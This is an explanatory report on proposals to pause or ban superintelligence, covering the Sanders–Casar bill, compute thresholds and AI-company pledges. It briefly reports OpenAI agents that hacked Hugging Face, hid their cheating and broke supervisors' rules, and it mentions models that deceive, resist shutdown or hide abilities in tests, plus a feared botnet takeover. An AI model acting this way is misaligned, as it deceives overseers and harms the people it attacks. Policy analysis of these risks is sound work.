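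After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit its plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, Roll Call reported. A board of experts would advise the department. If the approval rule covers only public release, a company could use a new model for its own research before the department had approved it. The department would still monitor the model, and the ban on superintelligence would still apply. But the gap matters because an AI that does research could help its developer build the next one.

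Casar highlighted the bill's "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. It is unclear what would happen to a system that had one of them. Roll Call describes a ban on such systems, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. In their 3 September summary, Sanders and Casar wanted the new agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands. A ban would make a developer's model illegal, while the other approaches might mean more monitoring or another round of training.

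Anyone who attempted to violate or circumvent either the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. An engineer who knowingly started a 10^25 training run during the pause could therefore face the same maximum sentence as someone who tried to build a superintelligence, even though many companies have already trained models of that size.

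The new department would also have to work with the State Department to seek international agreements banning superintelligence, and the September summary adds export controls and coordination with allies. The domestic ban and pause would not depend on other countries' agreement, so some people fear that China would take the lead.

### What the definition would cover

The 3 September version defined a system as superintelligent if it could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The ban would therefore have covered AGI, even a model that only equalled people across that range. The definition also included any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level, so a developer couldn't have avoided the ban by leaving out the last step.

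The later wording is narrower. As Stan reports it, a system would have to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. A model that only matched human performance would be legal, at least under the first part of the definition.

The new wording still doesn't specify which humans to compare the system with. Stop AI's proposal cites a claim that OpenAI's o3 model was the 175th best programmer in the world. Such a model is far superhuman at programming compared with an average person, but not compared with the best programmers. The Future of Life Institute avoids this problem by requiring a system to outperform "all humans".

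Applying the word "most" also requires a list of tasks, and whoever wrote the list would largely decide what the law prohibited. If the department listed 100 tasks and a model beat people at 51 of them, the model would count as superintelligence and be banned. Replacing two of those 51 with tasks that people still did better would make the model legal.

Other bills have used similar language with less serious legal consequences. For example, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, S. 2604, defines AGI as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. That definition appears in a provision about a steering committee that reports to Congress, so vagueness would at worst make the report unclear. Vagueness matters more in the Sanders–Casar bill because violators could go to prison. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't make clear what it forbids,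 and a defendant would have a decent argument that "human cognitive performance" is too vague.

| Text | Level of ability | Compared with | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop AI, on AGI | More intelligent and productive | Any one human | All domains |
| Future of Life Institute, in Hardin | Outperforms | All humans | Most cognitive tasks |
| Sanders and Casar, 3 September | Matches or exceeds | Humans, not specified further | A broad range of domains or tasks |
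| Sanders and Casar, 23 September, as reported by Stan | Exceeds | Humans, not specified further | Most domains or tasks |
| U.S. Senate bill S. 2604, on AGI | Has the potential to match or exceed | Human intelligence | Most cognitive tasks |

The other half of the bill's definition, the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, is even harder to test, though it doesn't need a list of tasks. Nobody can safely run an experiment to check for that ability, so evaluators would have to infer it from lesser ones such as hacking, persuasion or weapons design, and they would disagree about how much of each was enough. The 3 September version also gave "undermining the U.S. government" as an example of disempowerment, which a good hacking tool might do without being especially intelligent in other ways.

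Read literally, the precursor characteristics could cover models that companies already use. The OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face were clearly capable of deception. According to Axios, they tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules. An ordinary chatbot that can write a convincing lie on request is also capable of deception, and a model that explains basic chemistry helps a little with weapons design. If having any of these abilities to any degree were enough, the bill would ban most current frontier models. Casar says that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs, so he presumably intends a narrower ban. To narrow it, the department would have to specify how much deception or help with weapons is too much.

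Outside Congress, people use the word "superintelligence" even more loosely. Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would refer to AI in general as "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake.

### Supporters, critics and prospects

Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, names two. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher on OpenAI's Safety Systems team, thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, said the "most likely outcome" of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". A few endorsements don't show what most employees think, but they make it harder to dismiss the bill as the work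 of people who know nothing about AI.

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that also worries about superintelligence, did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" for taking the issue seriously but that Congress needs "a more measured approach". Earlier that month he had called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

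A milder option for Congress is S. 2938, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley that would set up a federal programme to test advanced AI and give Congress the results to use in writing rules. This would help with the problem of definitions, because legislators would know more about what they were regulating. But unless Congress also imposed a pause, companies could keep building stronger systems during the tests.

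Some critics, including people in the tech industry, object to a mandatory pause in the United States without an international agreement. Casar responded that letting companies set their own limits "is not how this works in any other industry". This is a good argument for mandatory rules over voluntary ones, but it doesn't address what happens if other countries don't pause. The bill addresses that with a duty to seek agreements abroad, and Sanders has urged Trump to negotiate limits with Xi, including a ban on superintelligence.

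The sponsors also say the bill would hold companies to their own promises. Sanders's office notes that in 2025 Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their systems became too advanced for them to operate safely. But each company promised only a conditional pause, and neither promised never to build superintelligence, so the comparison supports the bill's temporary pause better than its permanent ban. For the ban, Sanders relies more on the argument that nobody should build something that could act independently of human control. He also rejects pacing, which he compares to easing off the gas when racing towards a cliff.

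The bill has little chance of passing. The Associated Press noted that Congress has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. The bill may have more effect on the Democratic Party, whose potential presidential candidates were already competing to show that they took AI seriously. In the same week, Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced his own plan to regulate AI. Axios concluded that even if the bill fails, Sanders evidently believes there is an audience for much more aggressive policy.

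Some of that audience is on the right. Bannon, a former White House adviser to Trump, signed the 2025 statement. He also opposes data centres, as Sanders does, and attended the same conference on AI in September. But the statement sets conditions for lifting its ban, so his signature isn't evidence that he would support a permanent one.

### Whether a law can ban a capability

Developers mostly find out what a model can do by testing it after training. A company could therefore violate any ban on developing superintelligence without knowing it, and a regulator couldn't confirm the violation until the system existed. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the new department would supervise the system's destruction. That works if people still control the system, but if it is as dangerous as the sponsors fear, the order to destroy it might come too late.

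For the ban to help, regulators need enough time to act after a system meets the legal definition and before it becomes impossible to stop. A lower threshold gives them more time, which is the best argument for the bill's original "match or exceed" wording. People have a better chance of switching off a system that is only about as capable as they are. But a lower threshold also covers more ordinary products. The sponsors made the bill easier to defend by changing the wording to "exceed", but they left regulators less time to act.

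*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (Katalina, 2025) criticises proposals that define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction. Katalina argues that such a rule can't take effect until the harm has happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it. This goes slightly too far, because a law can forbid creating a risk, as drunk-driving laws do, without waiting for an accident. The harder problem is that nobody knows how to prove in court that a particular model could cause extinction. The disempowerment half of the Sanders–Casar definition has this weakness.

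Katalina would instead ban specific precursors, offering as illustrations the abilities to replicate autonomously, gather resources at scale and deceive people systematically. Each would need a precise threshold, and setting it would be the difficult part. Developers would be strictly liable, so prosecutors wouldn't have to prove intent or wait for harm. Sanders and Casar chose similar precursors, but the accounts published so far include no thresholds.

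Katalina also worries that an AGI ban would copy the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits companies from selling or using certain systems, such as those for social scoring, but still lets them build the systems internally. The penalties are mostly fines, which a rich company can treat as a business cost. The Sanders–Casar bill is much stronger because it covers development and includes prison sentences. Prison makes strict liability harder to justify, though, because American courts usually expect proof of intent or knowledge before someone receives a long sentence. But Stop AI points out that the leading companies openly say they are trying to build AGI, so prosecutors might find it easier to prove what a company intended than what its model could do.

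Katalina's model is nuclear arms control, with its figures of 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. The comparison is useful, but the nuclear ban doesn't depend on these figures, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most countries to make a nuclear weapon from any amount of material. The IAEA uses the 8 kg figure as a rough estimate of what one bomb might require, and plans its inspections around it. Nuclear law therefore combines a broad prohibition with measurable quantities that help inspectors spot a violation early. The Sanders–Casar bill similarly combines a broad ban on superintelligence with a compute threshold that applies before anyone knows what a model can do. The compute threshold is the weak point, because algorithmic progress keeps reducing the compute needed for a given capability, while the amount of plutonium a bomb needs is fixed by physics.

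Katalina's post, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, drew several objections on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. One commenter noted that many proposals already avoid defining AGI by its outcome. For example, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes forbidding people to own more than eight top AI chips. Katalina conceded that the original claim was probably too broad, but said campaigners often have no answer when a legislator asks exactly what they want to ban.

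Another commenter used the former US ban on assault weapons to show that a precise rule can still fail to achieve its purpose. That law listed particular models and features, and prohibited new magazines that held more than ten rounds. The commenter argued that many of the features were largely cosmetic and that equally dangerous hunting rifles stayed legal. An AI law could fail in the same way if a developer trained a model just below the compute threshold, or trained it to stop showing a forbidden behaviour in tests without removing the underlying ability.

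Katalina expects that policymakers will settle on compute thresholds if nobody gives them something better, and that company lawyers will then look for ways around them. Sanders and Casar chose a compute threshold for their pause. Unlike any of the precursors, a compute threshold can apply before training starts, so drafters who want a ban to work before and after training have a reason to combine a threshold with precursors.

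A third commenter would start with a deliberately overbroad definition, then narrow it as people learn more. Waiting for a perfect definition would leave less time to act and give the industry more time to build lobbying power. Starting broad seems sensible for the bill's pause, since the new department would be writing detailed rules for advanced AI anyway. It is riskier for the permanent ban. If the definition of superintelligence turned out to cover useful and harmless systems, Congress would have to amend the law, unless it had given the department the power to change the definition.

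## Training compute as the trigger

Most proposals for a halt use a compute threshold, mainly because it can apply before training starts. Scher and colleagues rely heavily on compute thresholds in their draft agreement for MIRI, but they would prefer to limit training according to what the finished system could do. They say nobody can yet predict that with confidence.

### Why compute is a useful proxy

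A developer can estimate how much compute a training run will need because it chooses the model's size and the amount of training data beforehand. Outsiders can check the estimate against the thousands of scarce chips the run requires.

More compute has also tended to produce better models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. To isolate the effect of compute, it compares models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in the same generation share training methods and data. Each tenfold increase in compute raised capability by roughly 0.4 points, about 70% of the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. But this estimate comes from only twelve models, and the newest generation gained much less from extra compute than the other two.

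Training compute is a weaker guide to capability when developers trained the models with different methods. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks. A regulator ranking the two by compute would probably have judged GPT-4.5 the more capable model.

Training compute also doesn't indicate a model's purpose, so MIRI's draft allows exemptions for things like self-driving cars and medical technology, even above its limit.

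### Estimating a training run

The standard estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the network does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. The training algorithm does about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters.

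DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, shows how this works. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a design known as a mixture of experts. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 37 billion parameters and by 14.8 trillion tokens gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 3 × 10^24 in MIRI's draft.

A rule has to specify that N means active parameters. If N counts all 671 billion parameters, the same formula gives 6 × 10^25, about eighteen times as much, which would wrongly put the model above PauseAI's threshold of 10^25.

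The rule also has to specify what counts as an operation. Chips can work faster on numbers with fewer digits, and developers increasingly train models in 16-bit or 8-bit formats. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, so a developer could argue that a run in 8-bit numbers contains no FLOP. MIRI's draft closes this loophole by counting either the total operations in the format used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher.

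### The thresholds compared

The thresholds in current proposals and laws range from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, leaving aside Stop AI's eventual cap of 10^12.

| Text | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^21 | Developers must show that they follow safety rules |
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 | Prohibited |
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | 10^22 | Developers need approval and monitoring |
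| MIRI draft | 10^23 | Further training of models that predate the agreement is prohibited |
| MIRI draft | 10^24 | Prohibited |
| PauseAI, October 2024 | 10^25 | Prohibited unless safety can be guaranteed |
| Sanders–Casar bill, as reported by Stan | 10^25 | Paused until a new department is running |
| Stop AI | 10^25, later 10^12 | Governments destroy existing networks |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Developers must notify regulators, assess risks and report serious incidents |
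| U.S. Senate bill S. 2938 | 10^26 | Developers must take part in federal testing |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Developers must publish safety information and report serious incidents |

The European and Californian thresholds are already law, but they trigger duties and don't stop anyone from training a model. Setting the threshold too high is a more serious mistake for a halt, because it lets a company build the model the halt was meant to prevent, not just avoid some paperwork and scrutiny.

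MIRI's researchers set their limit low for this reason, and to leave a buffer against better algorithms. They estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3 is one of them, so MIRI's limit would prohibit anyone from training a similar model today, while PauseAI's would allow it. MIRI's researchers cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent for a limit below existing practice, because it required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

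### What sixteen chips can do

MIRI's draft would let people keep up to 16 H100 chips, or other chips with the same total capacity, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. They would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations in about 18 days and the prohibition threshold of 10^24 in about five years.

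Scher and colleagues use assumptions less favourable to their own rule. They assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast. If the 16 chips were unmonitored, their owner could break the reporting rule by reaching 10^22 in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach 10^24 and break the main prohibition.

The rule is weaker against further training of existing models. MIRI sets the limit for this at 10^23 FLOP, because developers have already published the parameters of many large models and nobody can take them back. On MIRI's assumptions, 16 chips would reach that limit in 73 days, so someone could make a large, illegal modification to a powerful published model without owning enough chips to require monitoring. The draft suggests that the monitoring threshold might have to drop to eight chips, but this would only double the time to about five months.

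Larger hidden clusters would be much faster. A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation would complete a 10^24 FLOP run in 29 days, and Scher and colleagues aren't sure that governments could find a data centre of that size. Enforcing the compute threshold therefore depends on how well governments can track chips.

### How a fixed threshold decays

Algorithmic progress weakens any fixed compute threshold. Ho and colleagues estimate that it cuts the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. They found that better methods alone raised the capability of frontier models by about 0.297 points a year, while multiplying compute by e (about 2.72) raised it by 0.168 points. A year of better methods therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or e^1.77, which is about 6.

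A sixfold annual gain compounds to 216-fold over three years. A legal run of 10^24 FLOP would then produce a model about as capable as one that takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP today, which is above every threshold in the table. A developer could therefore obey MIRI's limit throughout and still produce a model that all of these laws and proposals would cover if someone built it today.

The same research gives a rough idea of how much a compute cap could achieve by itself. Frontier capability has been rising by about 0.55 points a year. If compute were frozen and methods kept improving at the same rate, capability would still rise by about 0.3 points a year. A cap would therefore roughly halve the speed of progress, assuming that compute and methods contribute independently.

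All these figures are very uncertain. The annual gain could be anywhere from 1, which would mean the threshold doesn't decay, to 50. The central estimate is about fourfold if the researchers use only the second generation of Llama models, and about twentyfold if they use the newest. MIRI uses a lower figure of threefold a year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024).

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute required by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. A threshold adjusted once a year could be badly out of date within weeks of such a discovery.

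Chips are getting cheaper too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the number of operations a dollar can buy grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. Together with a sixfold annual gain in efficiency, this would cut the cost of a given capability almost eightfold each year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $200,000 after three years, well within reach of a small company or a university.

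MIRI's limit of 16 chips would weaken in the same way. Even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, in three years a developer could do with less than one H100 what takes 16 today. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if this continued, and they doubt that governments could monitor them or should try.

### Whether a cap would slow algorithmic progress

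A compute cap might hold up better than these calculations suggest, because some improvements only help much in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing improvements from a small transformer, one at a time and then together, and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. The improvements accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, and less than a hundredfold even with improvements from other studies added. An earlier estimate had put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold.

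The researchers attribute most of the remainder to scale. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, the advantage of even an early transformer grows to about 350 times. That is a long extrapolation, since their largest test model had 29 million parameters and frontier models have thousands of times as many. If the extrapolation is right, much of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas was the growing benefit of a few old ones as companies bought more chips. They conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

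*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research organisation Forethought, applies this result to MIRI's cap. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew between 2017 and 2025, but would have doubled about every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training runs would work better than MIRI assumed, and that there would be less need to restrict research.

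This probably overstates how well the cap would hold. MIRI's cap is a million times higher than 10^18, so developers could still use many improvements that help only in larger runs. The evidence also concerns pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning depends on scale too, but calls the evidence deeply uncertain.

Researchers might also respond to the cap by looking for different kinds of algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that they may have developed algorithms suited to large runs because companies kept increasing compute. If so, a cap would give them a strong reason to look for methods that work below it. Past progress at small scale would then be a poor guide to progress under a cap, because few of the best-funded researchers were trying to improve small runs.

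In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) says he thinks AI companies probably measure their progress every few months. Compute grows relatively little in that time, so only a small part of the measured gain would come from scale. If he is right, most of the improvement that companies report would continue under a cap on training compute. But he is guessing how companies work, and he wants them to publish the data that would settle the question.

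The estimates have very different implications for a threshold of 10^24:

| Annual gain in efficiency | Source | Today's equivalent of a 10^24 run in three years | Time until a 10^24 run matches today's 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | Forethought, at a constant 10^18 FLOP | 7 × 10^24 | 7 years |
| 3 times | Estimate used by MIRI | 3 × 10^25 | 4 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2 × 10^26 | 2.6 years |
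| 20 times | Ho and colleagues, newest Llama models only | 8 × 10^27 | 1.5 years |

Under most of these rates, a fixed threshold of 10^24 could therefore support a pause of a year or two. It would not, under any of them, support the decades that MIRI thinks a halt might need. A long pause would need some way to change the threshold, and the dispute over small-scale progress affects only when it would have to change.

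### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, revealed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. Public estimates of the compute behind Claude have typically been too high, he adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of the models used far less than 10^26 FLOP, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). McCandlish also clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning, as backslashN noted on LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

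Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall outside the definition of a frontier model in California's law, and the testing programme in S. 2938 wouldn't cover them either, however capable they are. Both set the threshold at 10^26, and these models used "far less". Thresholds of 10^25 may cover many of them, though some could fall below that line too. MIRI's limit of 10^24 is a hundredth of California's, so it is the least likely to miss a frontier model.

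backslashN considers the disclosure really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on checking compute. One of these is Plan A, a proposal to publish new algorithms while monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. If a frontier model takes less compute than its drafters thought, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter adds that secret projects would be easier, so a pause couldn't last as long.

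Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same discussion, is less worried. He points out that Anthropic's statement covers most of the models but not necessarily the largest, and guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26. Even if newer methods cut this by a factor of three, another developer would still need about 10^26 to match it. His figures are also outside guesses, so Kaplan's remark that outsiders usually guess too high applies to them.

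Training a frontier model still takes a large data centre, so the disclosure doesn't mean that anyone can now build one in secret. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need almost 500 years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, and a cluster of 10,000 would need more than nine months. The disclosure is better evidence that legislators who rely on outside estimates may set their thresholds in the wrong place. They could fix this by requiring developers to report how much compute they use to train every large model.

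Kaplan also says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. This suggests that a cap on compute might slow progress by less than half. But he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to try out new methods. Thresholds for individual training runs would not directly limit these experiments. A company could run thousands of them, each below the threshold, and use the results to make its next legal model much better. A different kind of rule, a limit on a company's total research compute, would address this.

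### What the training total leaves out

The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D was designed for pretraining, but much recent progress comes from what developers do afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Around the same time, developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and put more emphasis on reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models improved results about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. By that estimate, a reasoning model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match an older model trained with 10^25.

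Reinforcement learning can take much less compute than pretraining. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, compared with 3 × 10^24 for V3 itself. Both numbers are rounded, but the later training clearly took a minority of the compute. MIRI's draft therefore sets a separate, lower limit for further training of older models. If a law counted only pretraining, a developer could shift effort to the later stages and stay below the threshold.

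Reinforcement learning complicates the count. Generating the model's attempts at each task takes about two operations per parameter per token, the same as answering a customer, and doesn't itself change the model. MIRI's draft includes reinforcement learning in its definition of a training run but doesn't specify whether these attempts count. Including them could greatly increase the total if a model tries each task hundreds of times.

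Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a small "student" model on answers from a larger "teacher", so the student acquires abilities that took far more compute than its own training. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of algorithmic progress because this extra source of compute would distort the results. A regulator who looked only at the student's training compute would be similarly misled. For example, a student trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would be below MIRI's limit even if its teacher had taken 10^26.

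A halt on large training runs wouldn't remove the existing teacher models. MIRI's draft lets people keep using current models, and anyone can download the ones with published parameters. MIRI's inspectors could still prevent distillation in runs above 10^22 FLOP, because developers would have to submit their data and use only approved methods, but the inspectors wouldn't see distillation in smaller runs. A regulator could add the teacher's compute to the student's, but this would be difficult when the data came from several other companies' models or from AI-written text on the web.

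Some models also become more capable when their users use more compute on each task. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes models that stop improving once they reach the most compute they used per task in training from models that keep improving beyond it. The second kind is more recent, and Tillman expects companies to get better at producing it. Such a model could pass a safety test on a normal budget and then show a dangerous ability for a customer willing to pay a hundred times more. Its training compute would be the same in both cases, so a threshold based on training compute can't distinguish between them.

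Scher and colleagues accept that their plan is vulnerable here. They designed it to prevent dangerous training, and say that controlling how people use models would require more invasive measures. They treat this as a reason to stop early, before anyone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running for longer. The agreement therefore depends on when it starts, and would have been easier to defend in 2025, when they wrote it, than at the end of 2026.

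### Lowering the threshold and other replies

Campaigners knew from the start that fixed thresholds would become outdated. Miotti's 2023 treaty proposal describes its thresholds as imperfect proxies that states will need to lower at yearly reviews as algorithms improve. An international agency would later take over this job and could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

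MIRI's draft allows faster changes when waiting would create a security risk. The head of its technical body could lower a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. The United States and China could each veto that approval, so either could restore the old limit, perhaps to benefit its own companies.

Lowering the threshold fast enough would also restrict much smaller training runs. To cancel out a sixfold annual gain, governments would have to cut a limit of 10^24 to about 5 × 10^21 within three years. That is below the level at which monitoring begins in MIRI's draft, and 16 H100s could reach it in little more than a week. Inspectors would have to deal with university groups and small companies that MIRI deliberately left alone. With a threefold annual gain, the limit would fall to about 4 × 10^22, which would still prohibit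 many runs that MIRI now considers acceptable with supervision. Lowering the threshold also wouldn't affect models already trained legally under a higher one.

Regulators would also need to know how quickly methods were improving. Under MIRI's draft, they would learn some of this from the supervised runs between 10^22 and 10^24, because inspectors could compare each new model with earlier ones that used the same compute. This is a good reason to have two thresholds, even if the lower one prevents nothing by itself.

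Another reply is to slow algorithmic progress directly. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on more efficient training, though they concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They argue that developers would otherwise make up for the missing compute with better algorithms. Forethought's analysis somewhat weakens this argument for a plan that caps training compute. It also suggests that research restrictions would fail if compute kept growing, because in a large enough run a method such as the transformer outperforms its predecessor so clearly that even a poor version would reveal its value. Forethought therefore doubts plans such as *AI 2040*, which would let training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while trying to hold back algorithms.

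Several proposals, including PauseAI's, combine compute with other triggers. Miotti's treaty bans human-level AI and superintelligence however little compute they take, and lets individual countries add rules based on benchmarks or dangerous abilities. Under a combined approach, regulators would use a compute threshold to choose which models to examine before and during training, and capability tests to decide whether a particular model has to stop. This would work fairly well for a distilled or heavily post-trained model that a regulator already knew about, but less well for one trained on a few dozen chips, because it would fall below the compute threshold and nobody would have a reason to test it.

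## Demands put to the AI companies

An AI company can stop training whenever its managers choose, without waiting for a government to enforce a legal threshold, so campaigners have taken some demands straight to the companies. They have asked individual companies to stop alone, each company to promise to stop if its rivals do, and the whole industry to slow down together.

### Stopping alone, or only if the others do

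In September 2025, hunger strikers made two different demands. Guido Reichstadter, fasting outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, wanted the company to immediately stop building ever more powerful general AI. Michaël Trazzi, outside Google DeepMind's office in London, wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would halt its frontier models if the other major companies agreed to halt theirs.

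Stop the AI Race has since put the second demand to the whole industry. It wants every chief executive to "publicly commit to pausing frontier AI development if every other lab does the same", SFist (2026) reported before the group's March rallies. The group says Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause. In February, PauseAI's British branch asked chief executives only to support a pause publicly, as a first step towards binding international regulation, according to PauseAI. They could do that without promising anything about their own companies.

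An example with two companies, A and B, shows why a company gives up less by making the promise than by stopping alone. Suppose each company does best by racing while the other stops, and both would rather stop together than race together. The numbers below are invented and show A's payoff, which combines profit and safety.

| A's choice | B races | B stops regardless | B promises to stop if A does |
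|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Stop regardless | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Promise to stop if B does | 2 | 3 | 3 |

If A stops regardless and B races on, A gets 0 instead of 2. The promise removes that risk, because A is free to race as long as B does. If B has made the same promise, both stop and A gets 3 instead of 2. The promise does worse than racing only if B stops regardless, since A then gives up the chance to pull ahead. This makes the demand awkward to refuse, because a chief executive who won't make the promise seems to be admitting that they would keep racing even if everyone else stopped.

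But A might also refuse because it may not be able to tell whether B has really stopped. If B secretly keeps racing with probability p, A's expected payoff from keeping its word is 3(1 − p). The probability p must be below one third for this to exceed the 2 that A would get if both raced. B also has a motive to cheat, because racing while A is stopped would give it 4 instead of 3.

Stop the AI Race's demand also doesn't define "frontier AI development" or say when a pause would end. Two companies could both make the promise and keep training, each waiting for the other to stop first, unless they agreed on a starting date. Because the promise depends on "every other lab" pausing, a single holdout would release all the others, and it is unclear whether the phrase includes Chinese companies or start-ups founded later. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* avoids the holdout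 problem by proposing that individual researchers pledge to stop work on AI capabilities for some months if enough of their peers across all the frontier labs pledge the same.

Most companies that accept the danger still refuse to stop alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people acting in their own interest both end up worse off. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on a LessWrong post, defends Anthropic on different grounds. He argues that if its leaders think AI has an 80% chance of going well in their hands and a 60% chance in anyone else's, stopping alone is a bad bet. However, the leaders of every company can believe this about themselves, and they can't all be right.

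### From pausing to pacing

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures that day, as Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and a later copy lists 1,171. Its signatories include Amodei, two of his co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter.

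The signatories' only request is that the US government back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means using AI to do the research that produces the next AI. The signatories think companies may be close to automating this research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them.

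The letter's signatories do not ask anybody to slow down now. They also don't suggest how fast is too fast or what should trigger a slowdown, and no company promises anything. The Decoder noted that the signatories disagree with one another, as their personal comments show. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the letter helps people recognise a "possible need" for coordination, though he would like the labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

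In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the state lawmakers who called for pacing in September asked all frontier labs to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for it. The framework was to last until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" progress on capabilities. Unlike the employees, the lawmakers asked the companies themselves to slow down together.

Amodei published his first essay on the subject on 12 September, a few days after the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says he changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and he was alarmed by the OpenAI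 agents that attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

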